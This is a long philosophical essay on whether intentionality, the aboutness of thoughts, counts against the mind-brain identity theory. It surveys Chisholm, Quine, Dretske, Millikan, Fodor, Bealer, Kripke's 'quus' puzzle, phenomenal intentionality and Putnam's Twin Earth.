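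Thoughts about real things raise a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a socialist, though she has never seen him. Her belief seems to be a state of Ava, but it would not be the same belief if it were not about Jospin, who may be far from her in space or time. It is puzzling how a state of one person could essentially involve another, and it would be just as puzzling if the belief were in Ava's soul rather than her brain.

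Perhaps thinking about something is not a relation at all. Bourget and Mendelovici (2024), in *Is Intentionality a Relation*, debate this question through a dialogue between two characters. Concretus finds it self-evident that thinking about Justin Bieber is a relation to him. Abstractus admits to being related to Bieber in various ways, such as living on the same planet, but denies that thoughts about Bieber consist in a relation to him. Cases like Vulcan favour Abstractus, at least if we want the same account of all our thoughts.

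Brentano's later view was similar, according to Moran. When someone thinks of a unicorn, their mind is in a certain condition, and "of a unicorn" describes that condition much as the adverb "quickly" describes how somebody walks. Fodor objected that seeing a unicorn and seeing a dragon would then be "seeing-unicornly" and "seeing-dragonly", two entirely different acts. We could learn no more about either act from the word "seeing" than we can learn about the meaning of "dogmatic" from the letters "dog", and how anybody learned the word would be a mystery. This is a serious problem for the adverbial view, but if some view of this sort is correct, the argument from Vulcan no longer supports line 2. Le Verrier's thought would then be a condition of Le Verrier, and it could be a condition of his brain, since physical things have plenty of properties that are not relations.

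One could instead follow Brentano's student Alexius Meinong, who thought that golden mountains, numbers and even square circles have special kinds of being distinct from actual existence. Le Verrier's thought would then have an object. Many philosophers reject such objects because they seem out of place in a world that contains only concrete things in space and time. If these philosophers are right, that is a reason to reject golden mountains, but not to think that people who think about them have souls. Even if there are such objects, we still have no explanation of how a soul could think about them when a brain could not.

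A dualist might answer that she doesn't need to explain aboutness because it is a basic power of souls, whereas nobody thinks it is a basic property of matter. Horowitz, in *Plantinga on materialism and intentionality*, discusses a related argument that Alvin Plantinga published in 2006. Plantinga argues that materialists have to deny that aboutness is a basic property of the brain or any of its parts, and that interactions among physical things could not produce it either. Horowitz replies that there is no reason to think they could not. He also thinks intentionality is neutral between materialism and dualism.

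Plantinga is right that materialists can't treat aboutness as basic, so they have to explain it in other terms, while a dualist can decline to. We also know a great deal about matter, and physicists never mention aboutness when they describe it, whereas we know hardly anything about souls. But our ignorance of souls is no evidence that they can be about things. A dualist who calls aboutness a basic power of the soul tells us where she thinks it is, but doesn't explain what it is or how it works. So far she has shown that materialists must explain aboutness, but she hasn't shown that they can't.

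Barz (2008), in *The real trouble with intentionality*, argues that intentionality is no threat to a naturalistic view of the world. He concludes that the project of explaining it naturalistically is misconceived, so materialists don't owe us an account of it. In his view, intentionality raises a problem in logic, which is how to defend Leibniz's law against apparent counterexamples from intensional sentences. Barz is right that this problem is neutral between materialists and dualists, since sentences such as "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" would create it even if Ava were a pure spirit. But it doesn't seem to be the only problem. Even if logicians worked out exactly how all such sentences behave, that would not explain why a certain state of Ava is about Venus and not about Mars.

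### Chisholm's three criteria

Chisholm approached Brentano's thesis by studying the sentences we use to report mental states. This has an obvious advantage, since people who disagree about whether there are any golden mountains can at least agree that there are sentences about them. In 1957 he proposed three criteria that mark a sentence as a report of something intentional:

- **Existence.** The sentence contains a name or description, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything the name or description fits. "Maria is looking for the last bus" meets this criterion, because she may or may not be looking for it whether or not there is one. "Maria is sitting on the last bus" does not.
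- **Substitution.** Replacing a name with another name for the same thing can turn the sentence from true to false. "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" may be true while "Tom believes that Tully denounced Catiline" is false, though "Cicero" and "Tully" are names for the same Roman orator.
- **Truth.** The sentence contains a that-clause, but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true. "Maria believes that the bus is late" doesn't imply that the bus is late, and neither does "Maria doesn't believe that the bus is late".

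Some reports of mental states do not meet these criteria, and some sentences about other things do. The criteria therefore do not sharply separate how we talk about minds from how we talk about matter. If they did, Line 2 might look like a natural explanation of the difference.

The sentence "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" reports knowledge, which is surely about things. It meets the substitution criterion, since Tom may not know that Cicero was Tully. But "knows" is factive, so the sentence implies that Cicero did denounce Catiline and therefore fails the truth criterion. It also fails the existence criterion, because Cicero could not have denounced anyone without existing.

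"She saw Romain Gary" fails the existence test, because nobody can see a man who never existed, and the substitution test, because anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar. The truth test doesn't apply, because the sentence has no that-clause. So even if knowledge has a weaker sort of intentionality than belief, for which passing the substitution test is enough, that weaker standard still wouldn't count seeing a thing as intentional. A defender of Chisholm could reply that seeing a person, in this sense, is not an intentional state at all. That would save the criteria, but it would also mean giving up line 1 of the original objection for this kind of seeing, so the objection could no longer show that such seeing is not a material state.

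There are also intensional sentences that have nothing to do with minds. Imagine a universe so small that the things that conduct electricity happen to be exactly the things that weigh less than a ton. It could be a law of nature there that copper conducts electricity, but it would not be a law that copper weighs less than a ton. Replacing one phrase with another that is true of exactly the same things has made a true sentence false.

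Chisholm could object that his substitution criterion applies only to names and descriptions of single things, and "conducts electricity" is neither. But the same problem arises for sentences about necessity, where the expressions we exchange, such as "eight" and "the number of the planets", do pick out a single thing.

The copper example also shows why it would be unwise to infer anything about the nature of a thing from the logic of sentences about it. "It is a law that copper conducts electricity" is intensional and "This copper wire is warm" is not, but both are about the same physical metal. Even if Chisholm's criteria had sorted sentences perfectly into two groups, we would have needed a further argument to show that the sentences in one group report something nonphysical.

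### Quine's dilemma

Chisholm thought he had such an argument, because he believed we can't replace reports of mental states with descriptions of behaviour. Harney (1984) states the idea carefully in *Intentionality, relations and objects I*. We never need intentional sentences to describe anything non-psychological, but to describe believing, wanting or hoping, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we don't need for anything else.

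The clause about special terms is there so that we can't claim a reduction just by inventing a word. For example, we could invent the verb "to latebus" and say "Maria latebusses" whenever she believes that the bus is late. The new sentence has no that-clause and no word for the bus that we could replace with another. But this would not be a reduction, because we would have invented the word only to describe somebody's mind.

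Attempts to define belief by behaviour become circular, because what Maria does depends on what she wants as well as what she believes, and wanting is intentional too.

W. V. Quine, a physicalist who disagreed with Chisholm about almost everything else here, agreed with him about this. There is, he wrote in 1960, "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary". He thought that this left us with a choice:

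- We can accept that intentional language is indispensable and that there should be an independent science of intention, and give up the view that everything is physical.
- Or we can keep that view and conclude that intentional language has no basis and that a science of intention would be empty.

Chisholm took the irreducibility of intentional language to show that Brentano's thesis was correct. Quine preferred to keep physicalism.

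We should reject this dilemma because it assumes that a word we can't explain in physical terms can't refer to anything physical, and many words are counterexamples. No physicist could say which arrangements of particles are predators without mentioning hunting and eating, but each predator, whether a spider, a shark or a hawk, is an arrangement of particles. The word "now" is another counterexample. A man may know that a meeting starts at noon on Tuesday and stay in his chair because he doesn't realise that it starts now. No date or clock time means the same as "now", but when he says "It starts now!", the word refers to noon on Tuesday, not to some extra moment missing from the calendar.

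Moran quotes Richard Rorty's remark that irreducibility is "never a clue to 'ontological' differences", and thinks this is close to what Brentano believed in 1874. Brentano held at the time that psychologists should describe mental states in their own terms, and that doing so would not tell them what the mind ultimately is.

"Never" may be too strong, because "irreducible" can mean two things. It can mean that no physical description has the same meaning as "believes that the bus is late". Identity theorists accepted this long ago, and it does not threaten even type identity. But "irreducible" can also mean that no physical description, however discovered, would fit all and only the people who believe that the bus is late. If that is true, type identity fails for this belief, as Putnam thought it would for hunger, though token identity could still be true. Quine's and Chisholm's reasons are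 about how we explain the meanings of words, so they support the first kind of irreducibility much better than the second.

Physicalists who reject the dilemma still need to show how an entirely physical system could have aboutness, because, as Fodor emphasised, they can't accept it as one of the fundamental features of the world. They need to find the physical facts that make one state about a bus and another not, as Dretske and Millikan have tried to do, but they don't need a phrase that means the same as "is about".

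### Timetables, maps and borrowed aboutness

A bus timetable consists of ink on paper, and it is about buses. It can be wrong, for example by listing a bus that no longer runs. A map can show an island that does not exist. So line 2 is false as it stands, and so is the claim that no material thing can be about something that doesn't exist.

Philosophers such as John Haugeland and John Searle reply on Brentano's behalf that timetables and maps have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who use them. If the wind blew sand into the words "The bus is late", the sand would not be about any bus, even if it looked exactly like a message Maria had written with a stick. Her message is about the bus because she means something by it. Her belief that the bus is late doesn't seem to depend on anyone's interpretation in this way, so its intentionality is original.

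A dualist can use this distinction to repair the objection:

1. Seeing and believing are about things in their own right.
2. No material state is about anything in its own right.
3. If *a* is *b*, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.
4. So seeing and believing are not material states.

The repaired argument is still valid, and timetables are no longer a counterexample. But they don't support the new line 2 either. They show only that some material things have borrowed aboutness, and others might have their own. Not all aboutness can be borrowed, since there would be nobody to borrow it from. That is a good reason to think that *something* has original intentionality, but it doesn't show that no material thing could have it, because that something might be a brain rather than a soul.

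Fodor believed that we think in a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine according to rules, as English words do. If the brain contains such symbols, they could be what has original intentionality, and English sentences could get their intentionality from the symbols.

The dualist may feel that this makes no progress. Symbols in the brain are patterns in nerve cells, and if a pattern in sand is not about anything, why should a pattern in nerve cells be? She is right that the pattern alone is not enough, but a state of Maria's brain also has connections to buses and to what Maria does. Her eyes produce it when the bus stop is empty at ten past nine, it makes her look at her watch, and it goes away when the bus arrives. All this can happen without anybody looking at the state and interpreting it. Connections of this kind may not be enough for aboutness either, but the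 sand example can't show this because the sand has no such connections.

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks what we call original intentionality is a product of natural selection. A map's content depends on what its makers designed the map to do. Dennett thinks evolution designed us, so our states are not so different from the map. On this view, nothing has original intentionality in the sense the dualist needs, and line 1 of her repaired argument is false.

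The comparison may not work. The people who drew the map had beliefs about the coast, and the map's content was borrowed from those beliefs. Natural selection has no beliefs for Maria to borrow from. It is an important part of the history of her ability to think about buses, but something can have a history without having borrowed content. We could therefore accept everything Dennett says about where our intentionality came from and still distinguish Maria's belief from the map. This would restore line 1 of the repaired argument, but it would not help the dualist defend line 2. If natural selection, a physical process, produced creatures whose thoughts are about things in their own right, that is if anything a reason to think that material states can be too.

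## Physical accounts of aboutness

Smart did not think aboutness was a serious problem for identity theorists. He thought machines like his self-steering aeroplane, which finds its way to Sydney with an electronic map, showed that purpose is not mysterious. In the same passage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains how Joe can desire a unicorn although there are no unicorns. He borrows a device from Quine and says that Joe desires-true of himself "possesses a unicorn". This relates Joe to some words, and both Joe and the words exist. Similarly, to have a belief is to believe-true some sentence.

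The aeroplane example helps to explain how a purely physical thing can pursue a goal. Quine's device lets us report Joe's desire without supposing that he is related to a unicorn, or to some special object that doesn't exist.

But neither example explains what makes a physical state about one thing rather than another. Joe's desire concerns unicorns only if the words "possesses a unicorn" do, and words get their meaning from the people who use them. Smart lets us substitute any sentence with the same meaning, so Joe need not speak English, but then we need to know what makes two sentences mean the same thing. The aeroplane's map is a map of south-eastern Australia because an engineer installed it as one. Its resemblance to the coast can't be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a man walking up a hill, which looks just as much like a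 man walking backwards down it.

Dretske, Millikan and Fodor each tried to explain how a material state could be about something without deriving its aboutness from anyone's thoughts. A successful explanation would help the case against the claim that no material state is about anything in its own right.

### Why error is hard to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why the crude causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, cannot account for error. On this theory, a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Cats are then not the only things that cause this state in her, so on this theory it represents that a cat or a small fox is present. That is true, so the theory implies that Joan has made no mistake.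 The same holds for anything else she mistakes for a cat, so her belief could never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

A frog raises the same problem in a simpler form. When something small and dark moves past, the frog's visual system produces a signal that makes the frog dart out its tongue. The thing is usually a fly, but if an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. On the crude theory, the signal means that there is a fly or a pellet, so it is true in both cases. We might like to say instead that it means that there is a fly, and that it is false when the frog snaps at the pellet.

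### Dretske on information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske used the mathematical notion of probability to define what it is for one thing to carry information about another. A state *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

> P(*s* is *F* | *r*) = 1,

which means that, given *r*, it is certain that *s* is *F*. For example, a fuel gauge that reads "empty" carries the information that the tank is empty if the tank could not have been anything else, given the reading. This assumes that the wiring is in order and other "channel conditions" hold. Dretske's original definition also mentioned what the receiver of the information already knows. He had to remove this when he used the definition to explain aboutness, because knowledge is itself about things.

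A threshold below 1 has odd results, though requiring a probability of 1 may seem too strict. Suppose 0.95 were enough, and a dashboard light made it 0.95 probable that the oil is low and, independently, 0.95 probable that the engine is hot. The probability of both would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the light would carry each piece of information but not the two together.

Information in this sense already has one feature that Chisholm took to be a mark of the intentional. When we report what a compass indicates, we can't always replace one description of a place with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a compass carries information about the location of the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, even if that is where they live, because no law of nature makes them live there. Reports of belief allow even fewer substitutions. If it is a law that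 current flows only where there is a voltage difference, an instrument that indicates the current also indicates the voltage difference. But a person who doesn't know the law can believe that there is a current without believing that there is a voltage difference.

If there are pellets around, the frog's signal doesn't guarantee that there is a fly, so it doesn't carry that information. At most it carries the information that something small, dark and moving is there. In a pond where only flies set it off, perhaps the signal does carry the information that there is a fly. Even then it can't be false, because a state can carry that information only if there is a fly.

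Dretske therefore added in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. A designer gave the gauge its function, but natural selection or learning can give the frog's signal a function without a designer. If frogs have the signal because it indicated flies to their ancestors, then it has the function of indicating flies, and it misrepresents the pellet.

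Dretske saw that the function is hard to determine. His example was a kind of ocean bacterium that oxygen kills. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the bacteria seem to have made a mistake. But we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Similarly, if the function of the frog's signal is to indicate small, dark, moving things, then it does not misrepresent the pellet.

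Dretske's solution was to require an ability to learn. If a creature can learn indefinitely many new ways of detecting flies, such as by their buzz or smell, no fixed list of sensory cues covers everything that could come to trigger its signal, and flies are what the triggers have in common. Philosophers disagree about whether this works. It also seems to imply that a creature can't misrepresent anything with senses that work from birth, and Dretske later appears to have dropped the learning requirement as a general condition.

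### Millikan on producers and consumers

Millikan starts from what creatures do with a signal, while Dretske starts from what it indicates. On Millikan's account, every representation passes between a producer and a consumer. Selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that controls the tongue consumes it.

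To find out what a signal means, we first identify the consumer's function, which is whatever past consumers of this kind did that explains why such consumers still exist. Then we ask what the signal had to correspond to for them to do this in the usual way. Diving saved beavers when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so a splash means danger at that time and place. If there was no danger, diving only wasted energy. More complicated signals follow more complicated rules. The length and direction of a honeybee's dance, for example, correspond to the distance and direction of nectar.

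The tongue mechanism has the function of feeding the frog. In the past, it fed the frog when the signal occurred and there was food present. So the signal means that there is frog food here now, and the signal is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

This account avoids two of Dretske's difficulties. Food only had to be present often enough for snapping to benefit frogs, not every time the signal occurred, so many signals can be false. The account also explains why the signal is about food rather than light or the frog's retina, since only food nourished frogs.

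However, Millikan's account may make the signal's meaning too specific. An infected fly could harm the frog, and so could a nearby crow, so the signal might have to mean that there is uninfected food and no crow about. Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing such a specific signal, which would require the eye to receive some information about infections and crows. The eye receives no such information. But it is not clear how this answer fits with her original theory, which mentions only what the consumer needs.

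Paul Pietroski raises a related objection with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. This keeps them out of the valley, where predators called snorf hunt at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the state means that there are no snorf here. Yet if we plant a red flag among some snorf, the kimu will run towards it. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red. Millikan accepts the consequence and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. For example, a tortoise may represent something as food, although it can't see that it is nutritious.

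Karen Neander agrees with Pietroski about the kimu. She thinks a sensory state represents what the system has the function of *responding* to. Being nutritious never caused anything in a frog's eye, so natural selection can't have favoured frogs for responding to it. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the signal represents. On her account, then, the frog is not mistaken about the pellet. It can still make mistakes, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

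Neander also has to explain why the signal represents something in front of the frog and not the light that reaches its eye. She answers that natural selection favoured the response to the light because it was a way of responding to the thing, and not the other way round.

Neander and Millikan agree about the frog's anatomy and history, so more facts about frogs probably won't settle whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet. Neander's account fits better with how vision scientists explain what a frog can see, while Millikan's fits better with why the frog snaps. A frog may be too simple for there to be one right answer. That would be little problem for the identity theory unless people's beliefs turned out to be equally indefinite.

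### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to explain error without mentioning functions. He proposed that a thought's wrong causes depend on its right ones, and not the other way round. Suppose Maria sees a lorry at dusk and thinks "bus". Buses and lorries can both cause this thought in her, but lorries cause it only because they can look like buses. If buses didn't make her think "bus", lorries wouldn't either, but if she learned never to mistake a lorry for a bus, buses would still make her think it. So her thought is about buses, and she is wrong about the lorry. Balog, in *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, similarly describes the theory as the view that a concept refers to whatever it asymmetrically depends on.

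The frog's responses to flies and pellets, however, don't depend on each other in the way Fodor needs. If the frog could no longer see small dark things, it would stop responding to both. But it might stop responding only to flies if it came to ignore anything with wings, or only to pellets if it came to ignore anything without them. Both responses depend on its response to small, dark, moving things, so the theory implies that the signal is about those things and, once again, that the frog isn't mistaken when it responds to a pellet.

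This may be the right result for frogs, but Fodor also has to explain why the dependence holds for Maria. The natural explanation is that she means to apply her concept to buses and only applies it to lorries by accident. If so, the theory presupposes what she means. Fodor can reply that he only needs the dependence to hold, whatever explains it. But he then has to show that it holds whenever somebody thinks about something, which is hard to check without already knowing what they are thinking about.

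### From signals to beliefs

The frog's signal always leads to the same behaviour, but what a belief leads to depends on the person's desires. David Papineau therefore starts with desires. On his account, a desire is for the result it has the function of producing, and it has that function because the result helped our ancestors or has rewarded us in the past. A belief is true under the conditions that guarantee that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, if a man goes to the fridge because he wants food, the belief he acts on is that there is food in the fridge, since that would make his action succeed.

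As it stands, the formula is too simple. The man also acts on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether he can open it, so the formula could only give us the truth conditions of all these beliefs together. Papineau suggests working out each belief's content by comparing the different sets of beliefs it belongs to. Even then, success can depend on things the man has no beliefs about, such as gravity. New desires are another problem, because nobody's ancestors benefited from wanting, for example, to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that once simple beliefs and desires have content, so do the concepts that make them up, and people can combine these concepts in new ways, but he would have to spell this out in detail.

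More recently, Papineau has extended his account to simpler creatures. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he argues that when one monkey gives an alarm call and another responds, the second monkey's behaviour determines the conditions in which the call is true. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a similar account to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that some computer programs use to represent words.

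So there is no complete physical account of belief. But some philosophers believe they can show that there never will be one.

### Bealer's accidental duplicate

In *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality* (1993), Bealer imagines that a being physically indistinguishable from him comes into existence by chance. It has no ancestors and has never interacted with anything. On any account that bases content on history, its states are not about anything, which Bealer thinks is absurd. He grants that it may have no thoughts about familiar natural kinds, such as water, but he thinks it could surely be aware that it is in pain, or that everything is identical with itself.

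He supports this with an observation about thinking. When somebody suddenly grasps the idea behind a proof, their experience changes, even if nothing changes in what they see, hear or feel. If the same physical change occurs in the duplicate, its experience should change too. Since its sensations stay the same, the change must be in what it is thinking.

Defenders of Millikan's approach usually answer that they are describing the real nature of thoughts, as chemists describe the real nature of water. Being able to recognise thoughts in everyday life doesn't make us experts on what they are, so we could be wrong about whether the duplicate has any. This answer is reasonable for the duplicate's apparent thoughts about buses, but less convincing for its thought that it is in pain, which doesn't seem to require a past.

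A materialist can instead accept that the duplicate thinks. Bealer is confident that it does because it is physically just like him, so his example suggests that the right physical make-up is enough for thinking. This counts against accounts based on history, but not against materialism. On Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, a state can acquire its function by having helped its owner survive, so the duplicate's states could soon come to represent things. Bealer thinks the example also refutes Fodor, but this isn't obvious. If content depends on what would cause a thought, rather than on what did, the duplicate's thoughts could be about buses from the start.

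### The demand for a general analysis

Bealer's main argument is more abstract. It asks what all intentional states have in common:

1. Either there is a general analysis of intentionality or there isn't.
2. If there isn't, intentional states share a property, their intentionality, that nobody can analyse in physical terms, so they are not purely physical.
3. If there is, it has to mention a family of natural relations between people and propositions, which are not among the relations that the sciences recognise.
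4. So either way, the traditional materialist picture of the world is false.

Unusually, Bealer grants for the sake of argument that materialists have a correct physical analysis of belief, another of desire, and so on. He thinks they still couldn't explain what makes all these states intentional. They could define an intentional state as a belief, a desire, a seeming or a decision, but this wouldn't explain why those states belong on the list, and the list might never be complete because there may be no limit to the possible kinds of intentional state.

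His own analysis begins with propositions. The proposition that Socrates is wise is about Socrates, even if nobody has ever thought of it, because Socrates is one of its constituents. Maria's belief is about Socrates because she is related to that proposition. This relation has three special features: it is contingent, it can hold whether or not the proposition is true, and it can hold for one proposition but not for another that is necessarily equivalent. For example, Maria can believe that she has two shoes on without believing that she has the seventh root of 128 shoes on, although the seventh root of 128 is two.

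Bealer adds that the relation must be natural, not one a philosopher has arbitrarily made up. He gives the example of two logicians who have very different bodies but think exactly the same thoughts about mathematics all their lives. The logicians are surely alike in some real respect, but Bealer thinks a materialist can't say so, because they have few physical properties in common.

An identity theorist can question the second line. People may be unable to state a general analysis of something because it has no single nature, but states that share no single nature can still all be physical. For example, weeds may have nothing illuminating in common except that people don't want them, but every weed is a plant.

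The third line is more interesting, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Bealer holds that believing would not be a *physical* relation even if we could define it in purely physical terms, because physical relations hold between things like particles, places and times, and never between a person and a proposition. An identity theorist can agree if "physical" has this narrow sense. She can still claim that each of the logicians' thoughts is a brain process, and add that the logicians are alike in what these processes do. Bealer says that some self-described materialists might accept his conclusion. But he may have a good argument against a type identity theorist who thinks that the only real similarities are those that physics describes.

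### Plus and quus

In 1982, Kripke asked what makes it true that somebody means addition by "plus". He invented another operation, which he called quus:

> *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose that Maria has never added a number as large as 57. Then every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus, because quus gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. We ask her for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. If she has always meant quus, she should have said 5. What makes it true that she meant plus?

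Even if she was always disposed to say 125, that does not settle that she meant plus. Her dispositions are finite, because she would die before she finished reading some numbers, and we can define a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. She is also disposed to make mistakes with long sums. If she means whatever fits her dispositions, these will not count as mistakes, which is the same problem as in the case of Joan and the fox.

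James Ross turned this into an argument against materialism in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). We can state it briefly:

1. When Maria adds, it is definitely addition that she is doing.
2. No physical process is definitely addition and not some other operation that agrees with it in every case that occurs.
3. So adding is not a physical process.

Someone might deny the first premise and say that Maria's thoughts are a little indefinite, like the frog's signal. Ross found this unacceptable because it would mean that nobody really adds or reasons validly.

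The second line is the better one to question. Maria adds long numbers column by column. For 68 plus 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and 1. She never checks whether either number is 57 or more, as somebody computing quus would have to. So a brain that adds differs physically from one that "quadds", even if both have given the same answers so far. And if she learned the procedure because it gave correct sums, then when she slips in carrying, she fails to do what she learned to do.

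A sceptic can reply that the procedure is finite too, and that it also fits "add in columns, but write 5 after the trillionth column". But we can invent such alternatives for anything. Salt that has always dissolved in water also fits the description "dissolves until the year 3000 and then doesn't", yet nobody concludes that it isn't definitely soluble, or that its solubility is immaterial. Bealer needed a distinction between natural and arbitrary relations to state his own analysis. A materialist can use the same distinction to say that when two operations fit what Maria's brain does, she means the natural one.

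This reply is less effective when both candidates are natural. Quine's example was a word that might mean either "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is one there is the other, so it is hard to see what causal connection could link a thought to rabbits but not to their parts. Another example is whether the frog's state represents food or small dark things. In such cases a materialist has to find something that favours one candidate, such as how the concept combines with others. For instance, someone counting rabbits will say "one" where someone counting rabbit parts would say "many".

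A dualist also has to explain what makes Maria mean addition by "plus". Kripke argued that no feeling or image in her mind could settle this, since a feeling doesn't determine how she should answer "What is 68 plus 57?" The same problem arises if the feeling occurs in a soul.

### Burge on error and malfunction

Tyler Burge objected in 2010 to any use of biological functions to explain aboutness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is a deep mistake to identify getting things right with fulfilling a function, and getting things wrong with failing to fulfil one. Truth is different from practical success. For example, a rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about there being a fox. Its alarm system may still be working exactly as it should, because bolting needlessly does the rabbit little harm, while failing to flee a real fox could kill it.

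The objection is a good one against anyone who equates misrepresenting with malfunctioning, but Millikan doesn't have to. On her account, a signal's function determines what it means, and the state of the world determines whether it is false. The rabbit's alarm means that there is danger, because bolting saved its ancestors when there was danger. It is false if there is no danger, even if every part of the rabbit is working properly. Burge could still doubt that what makes behaviour beneficial is ever the same as what makes a thought true. The kimu give him some support, since they benefited from avoiding snorf but seem to represent red.

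A related objection concerns mistakes that everybody always makes. If nothing were coloured in the way it looks, our colour experiences would always be wrong, even if they had helped us to find fruit. Mendelovici (2016) argues that theories based on tracking the environment can't allow for this, because they imply that our experiences represent whatever they do track. Marc Artiga agrees that teleological theories can't allow for clean cases of this kind, but he doesn't think they need to. Whether this counts against the theories depends on whether such cases exist, or could exist. The objection also gives dualists little support, because physical states could have content even if one physical account gets that content wrong.

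### The claim that aboutness comes from consciousness

Many of these objections come from a suspicion that the physical accounts leave something out. Bealer imagines a world where a system meets Dretske's conditions but nothing has ever been conscious. He thinks nothing in that world would really be about anything.

Some philosophers conclude that aboutness comes from consciousness. *Phenomenal Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, revised May 2026) describes the usual form of this view, in which some mental states are about things simply because of what it is like to have them, and every other intentional state gets its aboutness at least partly from these. If something looks red to Maria, she thereby represents redness, whatever caused her experience. If a computer fed a brain in a vat the same signals that Maria's brain receives while she waits for a bus, the brain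 would seem to itself to be waiting for a bus, and it would apparently believe that it was.

Supporters also think that consciousness can settle what a thought is about when causes and functions leave this open. Terence Horgan and George Graham argue that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts. If they are right, every abstract thought has its own distinctive feel, which many philosophers doubt. Adam Pautz agrees that aboutness comes from consciousness, but objects that the argument assumes the physical facts leave content open. Together with the theory, that assumption implies that consciousness isn't physical, so nobody with good reason to be a physicalist should grant it.

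The view also has trouble with beliefs that people hold without thinking of them. Maria believes that Paris is in France even while she is asleep, when she may have no experiences. Searle says such a belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Others say its content comes from its connections with conscious states, and a few deny that it is about anything. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the view a nonstarter as a general account. That judgment may be too harsh, because Searle's answer works quite well for Maria's belief. His answer is harder to apply to states early in visual processing, which never become conscious but which scientists describe as representing edges or distances.

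Recent defenders disagree about how closely experience and aboutness are related. David Pitt (2024) identifies certain experiences with states that are about things. White (2026) argues that aboutness depends on more basic experiences, which are not themselves about anything. He therefore has to explain how these experiences can make something else be about a bus, just as materialists have to explain how nerve cells can. Pitt avoids this problem but says less about what aboutness is.

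Even if one of these views is correct, it doesn't refute the identity theory. If aboutness comes from experience and experiences are brain processes, then some brain processes are about things. As Balog explains, Brian Loar, who helped start this line of research, was a physicalist. He thought that when we reflect on one of our own thoughts, we conceive of its meaning directly, by having the thought. A scientist who describes the same state from outside uses different concepts and may find nothing that looks like meaning. Loar held that the two ways of thinking can be about one physical state, much as Feigl had said about pain. So the identity theorist would have to defend her account of experience against Black, Kripke and Chalmers, but she would face no additional problem about intentionality.

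### What a successful account would show

Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent *could* represent the world. If Millikan or someone else succeeds, at least one material state, perhaps in a frog, is about something in its own right. The second premise of the objection is then false, and the objection fails.

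A successful physical account of aboutness would not by itself show that Maria's beliefs are states of her brain. A dualist who thinks souls affect behaviour could accept Millikan's account of content and apply it to souls. If a state of the soul has made people reach for food, and they reproduced because of this, that state could have a function and a content like the frog's signal. To rule this out, an identity theorist would have to return to Smart's argument from simplicity or Lewis's argument from causal roles.

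The failure of existing physical accounts of aboutness would not prove dualism. Maria's mental state could be in her brain even if every account so far is wrong about what makes it about a bus. Similarly, people knew that children resemble their parents long before anyone could explain how, and the explanation turned out to be physical.

A successful physical account of aboutness might create a new difficulty for type identity. If a frog's brain signal is about food because of what happened to its ancestors, then a frog with a different ancestry could have exactly the same signal without representing food.

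## Content that depends on the thinker's surroundings

Even if brain states can be about things, what they are about may depend partly on things outside the brain. Two people could then be in identical brain states but have different beliefs, so a belief that only one of them holds could not be a kind of brain state. In the 1970s, Putnam and Burge each described a pair of cases like this.

### Twin Earth

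Putnam (1973) attacked two assumptions that philosophers had usually held together: that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the things it applies to. He meant a narrow psychological state, one that does not require anything to exist except the person who is in it. Being a thousand miles from Paris is also a state of a person in one sense, as Putnam explains in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), but it is not narrow, because nobody could be in it if there were no Paris.

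Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for one liquid. The liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain looks and tastes like water, and the English speakers there call it "water", but it has a different chemical formula from H₂O, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In the passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, the year is 1750, and chemists on both planets will not discover the difference for about fifty years. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, Twin Oscar, with the same feelings and the same interior monologue.

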